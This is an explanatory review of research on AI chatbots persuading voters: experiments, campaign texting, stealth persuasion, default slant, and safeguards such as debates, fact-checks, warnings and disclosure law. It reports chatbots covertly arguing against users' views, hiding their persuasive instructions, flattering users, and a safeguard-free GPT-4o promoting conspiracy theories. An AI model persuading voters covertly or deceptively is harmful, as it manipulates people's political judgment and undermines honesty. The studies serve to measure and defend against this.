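These chatbots typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation, about as many as the AI persuaders in the 2026 comparison with debaters wrote in a single reply. The chatbots' instructions also emphasised listening and rapport, so their results probably do not show how persuasive AI could be with more facts.

The participants had to watch the video and pay attention to it. Chen and colleagues therefore asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how large the effect would be if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14% of the effect in the survey, with a range of 1% to 60%.

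### Chatbots in three national elections

*Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, which Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, tested chatbots that argued for real candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans explained their preferences in writing. The researchers gave each explanation to a chatbot, which they randomly assigned to support Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Each participant then exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot over about six minutes.

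Likely Trump voters who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of political advertisements, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump.

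But these shifts seldom changed how Americans planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Someone might move from 10 to 14 on the scale and still vote for Trump.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. Chatbots moved people in both countries about 10 points towards the candidate they had liked less. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved opinions by 10 to 14 points. The smaller shifts in the US presidential race may reflect how firmly people had already made up their minds about Trump, who was running for the third time.

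Conversations about a candidate's policies persuaded people more than those about personality. As in the British experiments, the use of facts and evidence was among the best predictors of success. The chatbots were told to be truthful, but in all three countries the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones.

Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to a real campaign. Vargiu and Nai add that voters outside an experiment hear competing messages and can ignore any of them.

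### How long the effects last

Several teams have contacted their participants again to see how much of the effect remained.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: GPT-4o on British policy issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Nature study: US presidential candidates | 1 month | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues: Claude on college tuition | 5 weeks | About 38% |
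| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: newer models on British policy issues | 5–10 months | 14% |
| The same experiments: human persuaders | 5–10 months | 5% |

The last two rows come from 2,782 people, most of whom had taken part about ten months earlier. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

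If an effect is still measurable after months, people probably weren't just telling researchers what the researchers wanted to hear. But most of the effect had faded by then, so a campaign that uses AI in spring would need to talk with the same voters again in autumn. If it waits until the last week, less of the effect will fade, but more voters will have made up their minds or already voted.

The share of the effect that lasts also depends on the question. The 38% in the table is for the effect on the proportion of people who supported lower tuition. When Chen and colleagues averaged three related questions about immigrants' benefits, 57% of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks.

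### From opinions to actions

A campaign needs people to vote, which takes more effort than moving a slider in a survey. To test whether people would act, Hackenburg and colleagues gave British participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Participants first talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, while a control group talked with an AI about something non-political. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

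Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Claude persuaded more people to give something, and its donors also gave more. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested more political actions. Across two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked with an AI that either discussed a neutral topic or urged them to sign one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To sign, participants had to open a separate website and enter their name and email address. The persuasive conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment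 and 19.7 in the second.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few data points, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It increased signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the strategies.

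So claim density, the best-supported explanation of AI's effect on opinions, may matter much less when the aim is to get people to act. Opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the cause, while the increase in petition signing came mostly from those who already had. A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to get its own supporters to vote than by using it to argue with its opponents' supporters. This is a guess, because the researchers did not measure turnout, and signing a petition during a paid survey is much easier than voting.

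### Getting voters to reply

Chen and colleagues tried to recruit people for chatbot conversations through ads on Meta's platforms. One ad offered a dollar to anyone who took part. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

From these trials and the price of recruiting survey participants, the researchers estimated that AI costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. But they assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its five-week effect of about 5 points outside the survey, while the video would keep only 1% of its own. With the experts' median answer of 14%, the video's lasting effect would be 0.7 points (5 × 0.14). Showing it 1,000 times costs about $50, so the cost per persuaded voter would be:

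$50 ÷ (1,000 × 0.007) ≈ $7

On that assumption, the chatbot would cost about seven to ten times as much as the video.

Campaigns began trying AI conversations. In 2024, the company Civox used AI to make almost 1,000 calls to voters in five minutes. Nearly all the voters hung up within seconds of hearing from an "AI volunteer", according to The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024).

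By the 2026 midterms, a growing number of campaigns were using AI to text voters, as CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who described himself as "personally pretty against AI". The systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about, and some try to change voters' minds. One provider, Convos, trains its chatbots on a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points, according to Deseret News (2026). NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports that campaigns use information from these conversations to shape later messages.

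Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of the voters it texted responded to the chatbot. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 people would produce 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long conversations.

A low reply rate can cancel out the advantage of conversation. In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI moved opinions 41% to 52% further in a conversation than with a single written message. If 1.7% of recipients reply, a campaign would therefore do as well with an ordinary text message that about 2.5% of recipients read as carefully as the participants did.

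Tadepalli also argues from the election results that if AI had been changing minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weaker evidence than the reply rate. Without a control group, we can't tell how Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and other events could easily have hidden a small effect. An AI-generated video also can't answer a voter's objections, so even if the advertisements failed, that would reveal little about whether AI can persuade voters in conversation.

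### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A persuader wouldn't need replies to text messages if it could influence a chatbot that people already use. Kalla (2026) tested this possibility in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a field experiment with 3,160 people.

Participants had access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

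The single overt conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of stealth persuasion, which shifted them by 0.034. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 21 and 1 percentage points, respectively.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The experiment supports this better than any survey could, since participants used the chatbot for their own purposes.

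But the effect may have been small because the hidden arguments were unconvincing or because the policy seldom came up. In the second case, a chatbot that steered conversations towards the policy could have a larger effect, though users might notice. Voters may also raise politics more often before an election, when some ask chatbots directly whom to vote for. The experiment covered a single economic policy, so it can't show what would happen if a chatbot gave slanted answers to those questions.

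### Persuasion without instructions

A chatbot can influence opinions even if nobody has told it to. In the spoken conversations about feminism, GPT-4o moved people towards one side when the researchers had given it no position to defend.

Written summaries can have a similar effect. Researchers had people read about two historical events, either in Wikipedia entries or in AI summaries. They then asked the readers about labour strikes and the use of school curricula to advance social justice, according to PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*. The AI's default summaries led readers to express more liberal opinions than the Wikipedia entries did, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*. When the researchers asked the AI to write with a conservative slant, its summaries made readers' opinions more conservative. The AI had changed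 only the framing, tone and emphasis of the facts, so checking each claim would not have revealed the slant.

In another experiment, researchers gave chatbots a partisan bias without telling participants. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* reports that people's opinions shifted towards the chatbot's side. The researchers had chosen obscure topics, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, on which few people had firm views. The result may therefore apply better to little-known races, such as one for county treasurer, than to a presidential race.

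Campaigns have started trying to influence these default answers. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that advised Democratic campaigns to state their candidates' positions on specific issues more clearly online, because chatbots draw on campaign websites. Chatbots also frequently cited YouTube clips of old interviews. Years later, a chatbot could restate a candidate's confident but wrong answer from one of those clips to voters.

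### Reach, effect and durability together

A rough estimate of AI's influence on an election multiplies three numbers:

change across all voters = share reached × effect per person × share of the effect that lasts

The experiment by Chen and colleagues provides a value for each. Of the people who saw their paid advertisement, 0.9% started a conversation. The conversations in their survey raised support for the policy by 13 points, and about 38% of that increase remained after five weeks. If a campaign matched these figures across a whole electorate, support would rise by 0.009 × 13 × 0.38 ≈ 0.04 percentage points, or about 440 people in a million.

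The table shows what happens when one number changes. The last row instead changes all three to fit a hypothetical case based on Kalla's experiment. In this case, half of all voters use a chatbot that secretly argues for one side until election day.

| Scenario | Share reached | Effect, in points | Share lasting | Change across all voters, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.9% | 13 | 38% | 0.04 |
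| AI twice as persuasive | 0.9% | 26 | 38% | 0.09 |
| No fading | 0.9% | 13 | 100% | 0.12 |
| Ten times the reach | 9% | 13 | 38% | 0.44 |
| Slanted chatbot used by half of voters | 50% | 1 | 100% | 0.50 |

Reach matters most because it has the most room to grow. Reaching everyone would multiply the total effect by more than 100, while preventing all fading would multiply it by 2.6, and doubling the effect on each person would take a much better persuader. The slanted chatbot therefore has a larger total effect than the open persuader, even though its effect on each person is only a thirteenth as large.

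The figure in the last row is probably too high. In Kalla's experiment, the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view, while a chatbot that favoured one party would often talk to people who already agreed with it. With about a thousand people in each group, an effect of 0.034 standard deviations is also hard to distinguish from zero. All the rows concern opinions on a policy, and people can change those opinions without changing their vote.

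### Limited attention or constant use

Researchers who expect AI to have little influence on elections emphasise how many people a message reaches. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the easy part and argues that getting someone's attention is much harder. Hackenburg and colleagues partly agree, although their AI beat every group of human persuaders. Their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is difficult to achieve when listeners aren't paid. They also point out that messages tend to vary far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

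One reason for more concern is that hundreds of millions of people already talk with general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. These users have chosen to pay attention, so the low reply rates of campaign texts don't apply to them. Repeated conversations might also renew an effect that would otherwise fade, although the effect did not build up much over Kalla's eight weeks of stealth persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

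Small effects can matter in close elections. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. At the starting values in the table, about 2,600 people in an electorate that size would change their opinions. With the slanted chatbot, about 30,000 would. If rival campaigns used equally good chatbots, much of the effect might cancel out, as it does with advertising.

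The evidence from 2026 favours the less worried view of chatbots run by campaigns, because so few voters replied. It is less reassuring about general-purpose chatbots, which already have the reach that campaigns lack. Their influence depends mainly on how slanted their answers are, and an ordinary opinion poll could not detect a shift of half a point.

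## Debate formats, fact-checks and warnings

In a televised election debate, a moderator can repeat a question, a clock limits each answer, and an opponent can object. Journalists check the claims afterwards. A private conversation with a chatbot has none of these safeguards unless somebody adds them. The conversation could also start with a warning that the chatbot will argue for one side.

### Keeping the question in view

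Displaying the moderator's question while a candidate answers helps listeners compare the two. In Rogers and Norton's mock debate, it helped many more viewers remember the question after the speaker dodged it. Because it works by aiding memory, it can't help viewers detect a false answer to the question that was asked.

There is no comparable result for chatbots. Chat users can usually see their question already, so keeping it in view might help them less than it helped debate viewers. Displaying the question could help more when a user asks several things at once, such as whether crime has risen, where and why, and the chatbot answers only the easiest part. If a campaign's chatbot starts the conversation, there may be no question to display.

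### Limiting how much a speaker can say

Debates usually give candidates equal time, so neither can win just by making more claims. The rule's effect on voters is hard to measure because both candidates follow it. But when Hackenburg and colleagues made their AI write as briefly and slowly as human debaters, it was no longer more persuasive than the humans.

Shortening an AI's replies may not be enough to make it less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 argue against it. The usual version of the AI wrote 1,226 words per conversation and reduced belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. A version told to be as brief as possible while still persuading wrote 588 words and reduced belief by 13.8 points, but the difference between the two reductions was not reliable.

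The brief version still made 17.7 factual claims per conversation, compared with 26.2 for the usual one. It therefore made more claims per 100 words (3.0 against 2.1). The British debate experiments suggested that each halving of the number of claims costs about 2.6 points of persuasive effect. At that rate, the expected loss here would be small:

log₂(26.2 ÷ 17.7) × 2.6 ≈ 1.5 points

The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, so the two sets of results are compatible. A word limit may have little effect if the AI cuts everything except its claims.

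A limit on the number of claims would be more direct, but it would remove true claims as well as false ones. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it reduced belief in the conspiracy theories by only 3.8 points. A strict limit could therefore also make a chatbot less persuasive when it is correcting a mistake.

Unlike debate viewers, chat users can ask for more, so a limit on each reply would slow the claims down without limiting their total number. This could still help if people used the extra time to check the claims.

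### Follow-up questions and an opponent's reply

A good follow-up question can reveal that a candidate has left something out, and an opponent has a reason to look for mistakes. But opponents also object with little basis, as Clementson found with accusations of dodging in US presidential debates.

Researchers have tested a similar format in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides which is right. They developed it so that people could supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about Covid-19 were true. Half of them accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and half were sceptical of it.

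In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides of a claim over three rounds. In others, one copy argued a randomly chosen side. The AIs had scientific sources to cite, and participants could question them in both formats.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the subject. Participants either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of up to 100 words, or interacted with a single AI. The table shows how often people chose the right answer in each experiment.

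| Experiment | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Two opposing AIs | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One AI | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two opposing AIs | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One AI | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both experiments, people became more accurate with two opposing AIs but not with one. In the Covid-19 experiment, they also changed their answers less often with two AIs (about 26% of sessions) than with one (37%). So the debate format reduced the AI's influence, but the changes people did make were more often improvements.

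A single AI was very persuasive whichever side it took. Participants switched to the right answer in 75% of sessions when it correctly disagreed with them, and gave up the right answer in 51% when it wrongly disagreed. Adding an opposing AI helped people who accepted the scientific consensus the most. They gave up a right answer in 8.6% of all their sessions with two AIs, compared with 22.9% with one. Sceptics also did better with two, but the difference was not statistically significant.

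Participants were also better calibrated after a debate. Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says "50%" scores 0.25. Participants scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing from one AI, so after a one-sided conversation they scored worse than if they had always said "50%".

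Participants could question the single AI too, so follow-up questions alone did not make them more accurate. They may not have known enough to ask the right questions, and the only answers came from the AI that was trying to persuade them. A professional interviewer might do better.

The 16-point increase that Carro and colleagues found is more modest than it sounds, because the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only a little above it. In the earlier research they review, debate helped when the AIs could read a source that the judges couldn't see, but it was less reliable without this advantage. Like those judges, a voter who asks a chatbot about crime statistics often can't see the source.

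All these questions had right answers. On a policy question, such as whether to spend more on police or on schools, two equally good AI advocates might cancel each other out. People's opinions would then move less, but that wouldn't show they had made a better decision.

In a private chat, political opponents don't know what the chatbot has said and can't reply. A voter could ask a second chatbot for the opposing case, but someone who has just heard a convincing argument may see no need to.

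### Fact-checking candidates and chatbots

Fact-checkers try to correct a false belief after a speaker has spread it. Fact-checks might also reduce support for the speaker, but the evidence for that is weaker.

Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2020), in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*, studied both effects during the 2016 US presidential election. In his speech at the Republican convention, Donald Trump had described an America with rising crime, although FBI figures showed a long decline. The researchers randomly assigned about 4,200 Americans in two samples to read one of five articles:

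- an article about birdwatching
- a news report of Trump's claims
- the same report with a fact-check that cited the FBI figures
- the report and fact-check, followed by a denial from Trump's campaign chairman
- all of these, plus the chairman's suggestion that people couldn't trust the FBI.

Participants then rated the change in crime on a five-point scale, where higher numbers meant a larger increase. In one sample, Trump supporters gave an average rating of 4.17 after reading his claims alone and 3.31 after reading the fact-check as well. The chairman's denial (3.62) and his attack on the FBI (3.65) both weakened the correction but didn't cancel it.

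Trump's supporters accepted the correction, but they rated the article as less accurate and less fair when it included the fact-check. The fact-check had no significant effect on how favourably either candidate's supporters viewed Trump.

People could have heard about the crime figures in the weeks between the speech and the experiment, so the researchers ran a second experiment on the night of a presidential debate. They asked 1,546 people to watch it and surveyed them as soon as it ended. A randomly chosen half read a correction of Trump's claim that Michigan and Ohio were losing thousands of jobs. Supporters of both candidates who read it had more accurate beliefs about unemployment in those states. Five days later, Trump supporters who had read it were less likely to say he had won the debate, but the correction had not detectably changed their opinion of him or their vote.

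One likely explanation is that people support a candidate for many reasons, so correcting one false claim leaves their other reasons in place. Trump was also unusually well known, and the researchers tested only one correction at a time. *Fact-Checking Election-Campaign Misinformation* describes the same pattern in earlier research on established politicians, where corrections made people's factual beliefs more accurate but hardly affected their support.

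Fact-checks may hurt lesser-known candidates more than well-known ones. The political scientist Amanda Wintersieck showed 321 people an edited debate from the 2013 election for governor of New Jersey. In some versions, a banner at the bottom of the screen fact-checked a candidate's statements. When the statements were labelled false, people rated the candidate's performance lower and were less willing to vote for the candidate. A "half true" rating had about the same effect as no fact-check. It didn't matter whether the fact-check came from Fox News, MSNBC or the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact.

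This result is less certain than those from 2016, because the experiment had at least ten versions, with only about 30 people in each. The experiment also differed from the 2016 work in several ways, so the lesser-known candidates may not be the reason for the different result. For example, the banners appeared during the debate, before viewers had decided how well the candidates had done.

Corrections can also undo the effect of a dishonest chatbot. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued that the theory was true, which raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told these participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation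 rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. When they repeated the experiment with the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4.

The correction of Trump's crime claims was about as effective. The fall from 4.17 to 3.31 on a five-point scale equals about 21 points on a 100-point scale. In both cases, people changed a factual belief. The AI experiment did not measure support for a candidate, so it can't show whether a correction would also reverse a chatbot's effect on someone's vote.

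The AI correction also had advantages that most fact-checks lack. It came immediately, dealt with what the participant had just read, and included the news that the first AI had been deceptive. Every misled participant received that news, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the rebuttal.

When a candidate says on television that crime has doubled, fact-checkers can publish one correction for the whole audience. A chatbot can give every voter a different false figure, and fact-checkers won't know unless someone shares the conversation. Correcting individual claims also may not prepare people for the next false one. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with AI reduced false beliefs but did not build a lasting ability to tell true claims from false ones.

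### Warning people in advance

A forewarning tells people that someone is about to try to persuade them, so they can look out for one-sided arguments and think of objections as they listen. Rogers and Norton's instruction to check for dodging worked similarly.

Inoculation adds practice by showing people a weak version of a misleading argument so that they can resist stronger ones later. For example, a lesson could show voters a claim that crime has doubled, then explain that the claim compares a quiet January with a busy July. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), the psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. A 2010 meta-analysis found that inoculation can also protect people against arguments that the lesson didn't cover. Taking part may work better than watching. Making misleading content in the online game *Bad News* built more resistance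 than passive exposure did.

The main evidence on a simple warning about AI comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 2026), which reports two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Before a conversation with an AI, some participants read a short paragraph warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

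In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty. The AI argued against people's initial opinions, or for a randomly chosen side if they had started near the middle of the scale. Some people in the second experiment learned which side the AI would take.

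The warning reduced the change in opinion by 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, although the second result narrowly missed statistical significance. Telling people which side the AI would take reduced it by 3.5 points, which is not significantly different. Across all topics and types of appeal combined, the warnings reduced the change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%).

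That percentage differs from the one calculated from the averages. Opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points without a warning, and the combined reduction was 2.1 points, or about a quarter of that. The two methods of averaging weight the topics differently, which probably explains the difference. Also, no group answered twice without meeting a persuader. People with strong opinions often give a more moderate answer the second time, and here that would look like persuasion. If this happened, the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasive effect than the figures suggest.

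A more revealing notice had a similar effect in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, in which 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot in July 2026. The chatbot's instructions told it to persuade people with facts and not to reveal this goal. Without a notice, it moved opinions by 12.6 points. Among people who had seen a card quoting the instructions, the shift was 6.3 points. They also argued back more in their heads and found the chatbot more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier. (A label that only said "AI" made no meaningful difference.)

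Other warnings have not worked. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels describing an AI's flattery changed what users thought of the AI but did not make them less likely to follow its advice. The researchers suggest this may be because flattery works by making people feel understood, and a label doesn't change that feeling. If so, warnings may protect people better against one-sided arguments than against a pleasant manner.

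### Do warnings make people reject the truth?

Warnings would be a poor safeguard if they made people doubt everything. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in general trust in AI after warnings, with an estimated change of less than 1 point on a 100-point scale. But they did not measure whether participants believed the AI's individual claims, and people who trust AI in general can still reject accurate claims in a particular conversation. The researchers leave the effect on beneficial persuasion to future work.

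The warning may have reduced the influence of accurate claims. In the 2025 British experiments, an automated checker rated 81% of the AI's claims as accurate. If the share was similar here, and accurate and inaccurate claims were equally persuasive, ignoring every inaccurate claim would have reduced the effect by only about a fifth. A reduction of nearly half would mean that people had discounted accurate claims too. Discounting them isn't always a mistake, because a list of true facts can still mislead if it leaves out everything on the other side.

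The best evidence on the other side comes from *Just the Facts*, in which the AI argued against conspiracy theories. The researchers told one group beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief in the theories fell by 9.1 points in that group, compared with 10.9 without the warning. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers estimated a probability of 97% or more that at least half of the effect remained. Presenting the conversation as a debate didn't detectably weaken the effect either.

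So a warning doesn't necessarily stop people from accepting good evidence. But people in this experiment were warned only that the AI would try to persuade them, not that it might be biased or inaccurate. With 132 people in the warned group, the experiment could also have failed to detect a one-third reduction in the effect.

A better test would randomly vary both the warning and the truth of what the AI says, then measure discernment:

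discernment = average belief in true claims − average belief in false claims

Suppose that, without a warning, people rate true claims 80 on average and false ones 60, so their discernment, the difference between the two, is 20. If a warning lowers the ratings to 70 and 50, people have become more sceptical but no better at telling true claims from false ones. A warning should increase discernment, as it would if the ratings fell to 78 and 45, a difference of 33.

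More active lessons might have that effect. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people learned about AI by playing the part of a language model in training. This made them harder to persuade, and they showed signs of becoming more discerning rather than rejecting everything.

### Building the safeguards into a chat

Developers could adapt each safeguard for a chatbot, though most of the versions in the table are proposals that need testing in political conversations.

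| Safeguard | Possible version for a chat | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Visible question | The user's question stays at the top of the screen until the user marks it as answered | Untested |
| Limit on length | Each reply contains at most three factual claims, and the user can ask for more | Researchers have tested shorter and slower replies, but a limit on claims is untested |
| Follow-up questions | The screen suggests questions such as "Compared with which year?" | Untested |
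| Opponent's reply | A button brings in a second AI, which argues the other side at the same length | Improved accuracy on factual questions, but untested on candidates |
| Fact-check | A separate program marks false claims and links to a source | A correction after the conversation worked, but marking claims during it is untested |
| Warning | A card shows the chatbot's instructions before the conversation starts | Halved the persuasive effect in one conversation, but repeated use is untested |

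An independent organisation would have to run some of these features, because a campaign could overlook false claims when checking its own facts, or make an opposing AI it supplied argue badly.

*LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes a separate AI that watches a conversation for manipulation and helps the user, who still makes the decisions. The persuader could mislead this AI too. Carro and colleagues had language models judge the debates in place of people. When they heard both sides, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The fall was not statistically significant, but an AI monitor may not benefit from hearing both sides the way people did.

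Warnings can also lose their effect when people see them too often. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that disclaimers about AI mistakes did not substantially reduce trust, and that a banner at the top of the page had the least influence. The researchers suggest that people may come to treat a standard warning as part of the page. A chatbot could avoid this by showing a warning only when it is instructed to persuade, but nobody has tested whether users would keep noticing such warnings over months.

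Campaigns have a reason not to show such a warning. In the British experiment with the card, people who read the chatbot's instructions resisted it, found the campaign's methods less acceptable, and supported stronger penalties against the campaign. A campaign that voluntarily revealed its chatbot's instructions would be at a disadvantage against a rival that kept its own hidden.

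## Disclosure and accuracy rules

A law could make every campaign reveal its chatbot's instructions, so that no rival could gain by hiding them. Election law already requires sponsors of advertisements to identify themselves, and newer AI laws require chatbots to identify themselves as AI. Neither kind of law generally requires a chatbot's claims about crime to be true.

### Election rules for human persuaders

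Sponsor rules show voters who is behind a message. A 2002 US law requires candidates to state in their television and radio advertisements that they approve the message. Supporters of this "stand by your ad" rule hoped that candidates would make fewer harsh attacks if they had to do so in person. Since November 2023, digital campaign material in the United Kingdom has had to carry an imprint with the name and address of the people behind it. EU Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires a political advertisement to name its sponsor, identify the election it concerns and disclose whether the sponsor aimed it at particular groups.

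A sponsor's name can reveal a motive, but it doesn't show whether a claim is true. In Orchinik and Rand's work, an AI was less persuasive when people read a notice before the conversation saying which side it would take. A sponsor's name in small print at the end of an advertisement may have less effect.

Other rules stop broadcasters from favouring one side. A US station that gives or sells time to one candidate must offer rivals the same opportunity, with exceptions for news programmes. British broadcasters must cover politics with "due impartiality" and can't carry political advertisements. Hearing both sides may improve voters' judgment, as it did in the experiments with two opposing AIs, but equal time doesn't ensure that either side is accurate. US stations can't censor a candidate's advertisement, even if it contains a false claim.

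Some countries also have a silence period. France bans campaigning from the day before the vote, and British broadcasters stop discussing election issues while the polls are open. Silence gives voters time to think and makes it harder to spread a false claim too late for anyone to answer it. It probably does little to reverse earlier persuasion. In the British experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. If the effect faded by the same proportion each day, it would shrink by only about 3% during one day of silence (1 − 0.4^(1/30) ≈ 0.03).

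These rules apply to advertisers, campaigners and broadcasters, so they generally don't cover a private conversation with a general-purpose chatbot. If a voter asks ChatGPT on election morning which candidate is tougher on crime, there is no sponsor to disclose, and rival candidates have no right to reply to the answer. If a campaign paid to appear in the answer, advertising rules would probably apply.

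### AI laws and private conversations

Laws written for AI come closer to covering such a conversation. The table lists some of the main ones in the European Union and the United States. The dates for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, come from the timeline in FEDIL's *AI Act update*.

| Rule | What it does | Does it cover a private chat with a general chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 (since February 2025) | Bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm | Yes, but ordinary persuasion probably falls short of the ban |
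| AI Act, Article 50(1) (since August 2026) | Makes providers design chatbots that tell people they are AI | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) (since August 2026) | Requires labels on deepfakes and on some published AI text about matters of public interest | Not if only the user sees the text |
| AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Sets stricter requirements for systems intended to influence elections or voting | Generally not, because a general chatbot has no such intended purpose |
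| US ruling on AI voices (February 2024) | Treats AI voices as "artificial" under the law on automated calls, so callers generally need consent | No |
| California's bot law (since July 2019) | Bans hiding that a bot is artificial in order to influence a vote | Only if the chatbot misleads people about being a bot |

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The changes postponed the high-risk rules but expanded the list of banned practices in Article 5 from eight to ten, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the additions target AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, so they don't affect political persuasion.

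The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how Article 50 treats public and private text. An AI summary of an article about a town council's decision needs a label if a newspaper posts it on its website, unless a person has reviewed the summary and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A news summary that a chatbot writes for one user doesn't need that label. The user only has to know that the chatbot is an AI.

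One clear notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier situations, such as financial, legal and health advice, but doesn't mention advice on how to vote. Developers can't hide the notice in their terms and conditions or rely on a vague word such as "assistant". Phone calls need a spoken statement, because a special tone alone isn't enough.

AI agents, which carry out tasks for someone, must also disclose who they are acting for. If a campaign used an agent to text voters, the requirement would work much like a sponsor rule. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Users also can't learn from the Article 50 notice that a developer has instructed its chatbot to favour a candidate.

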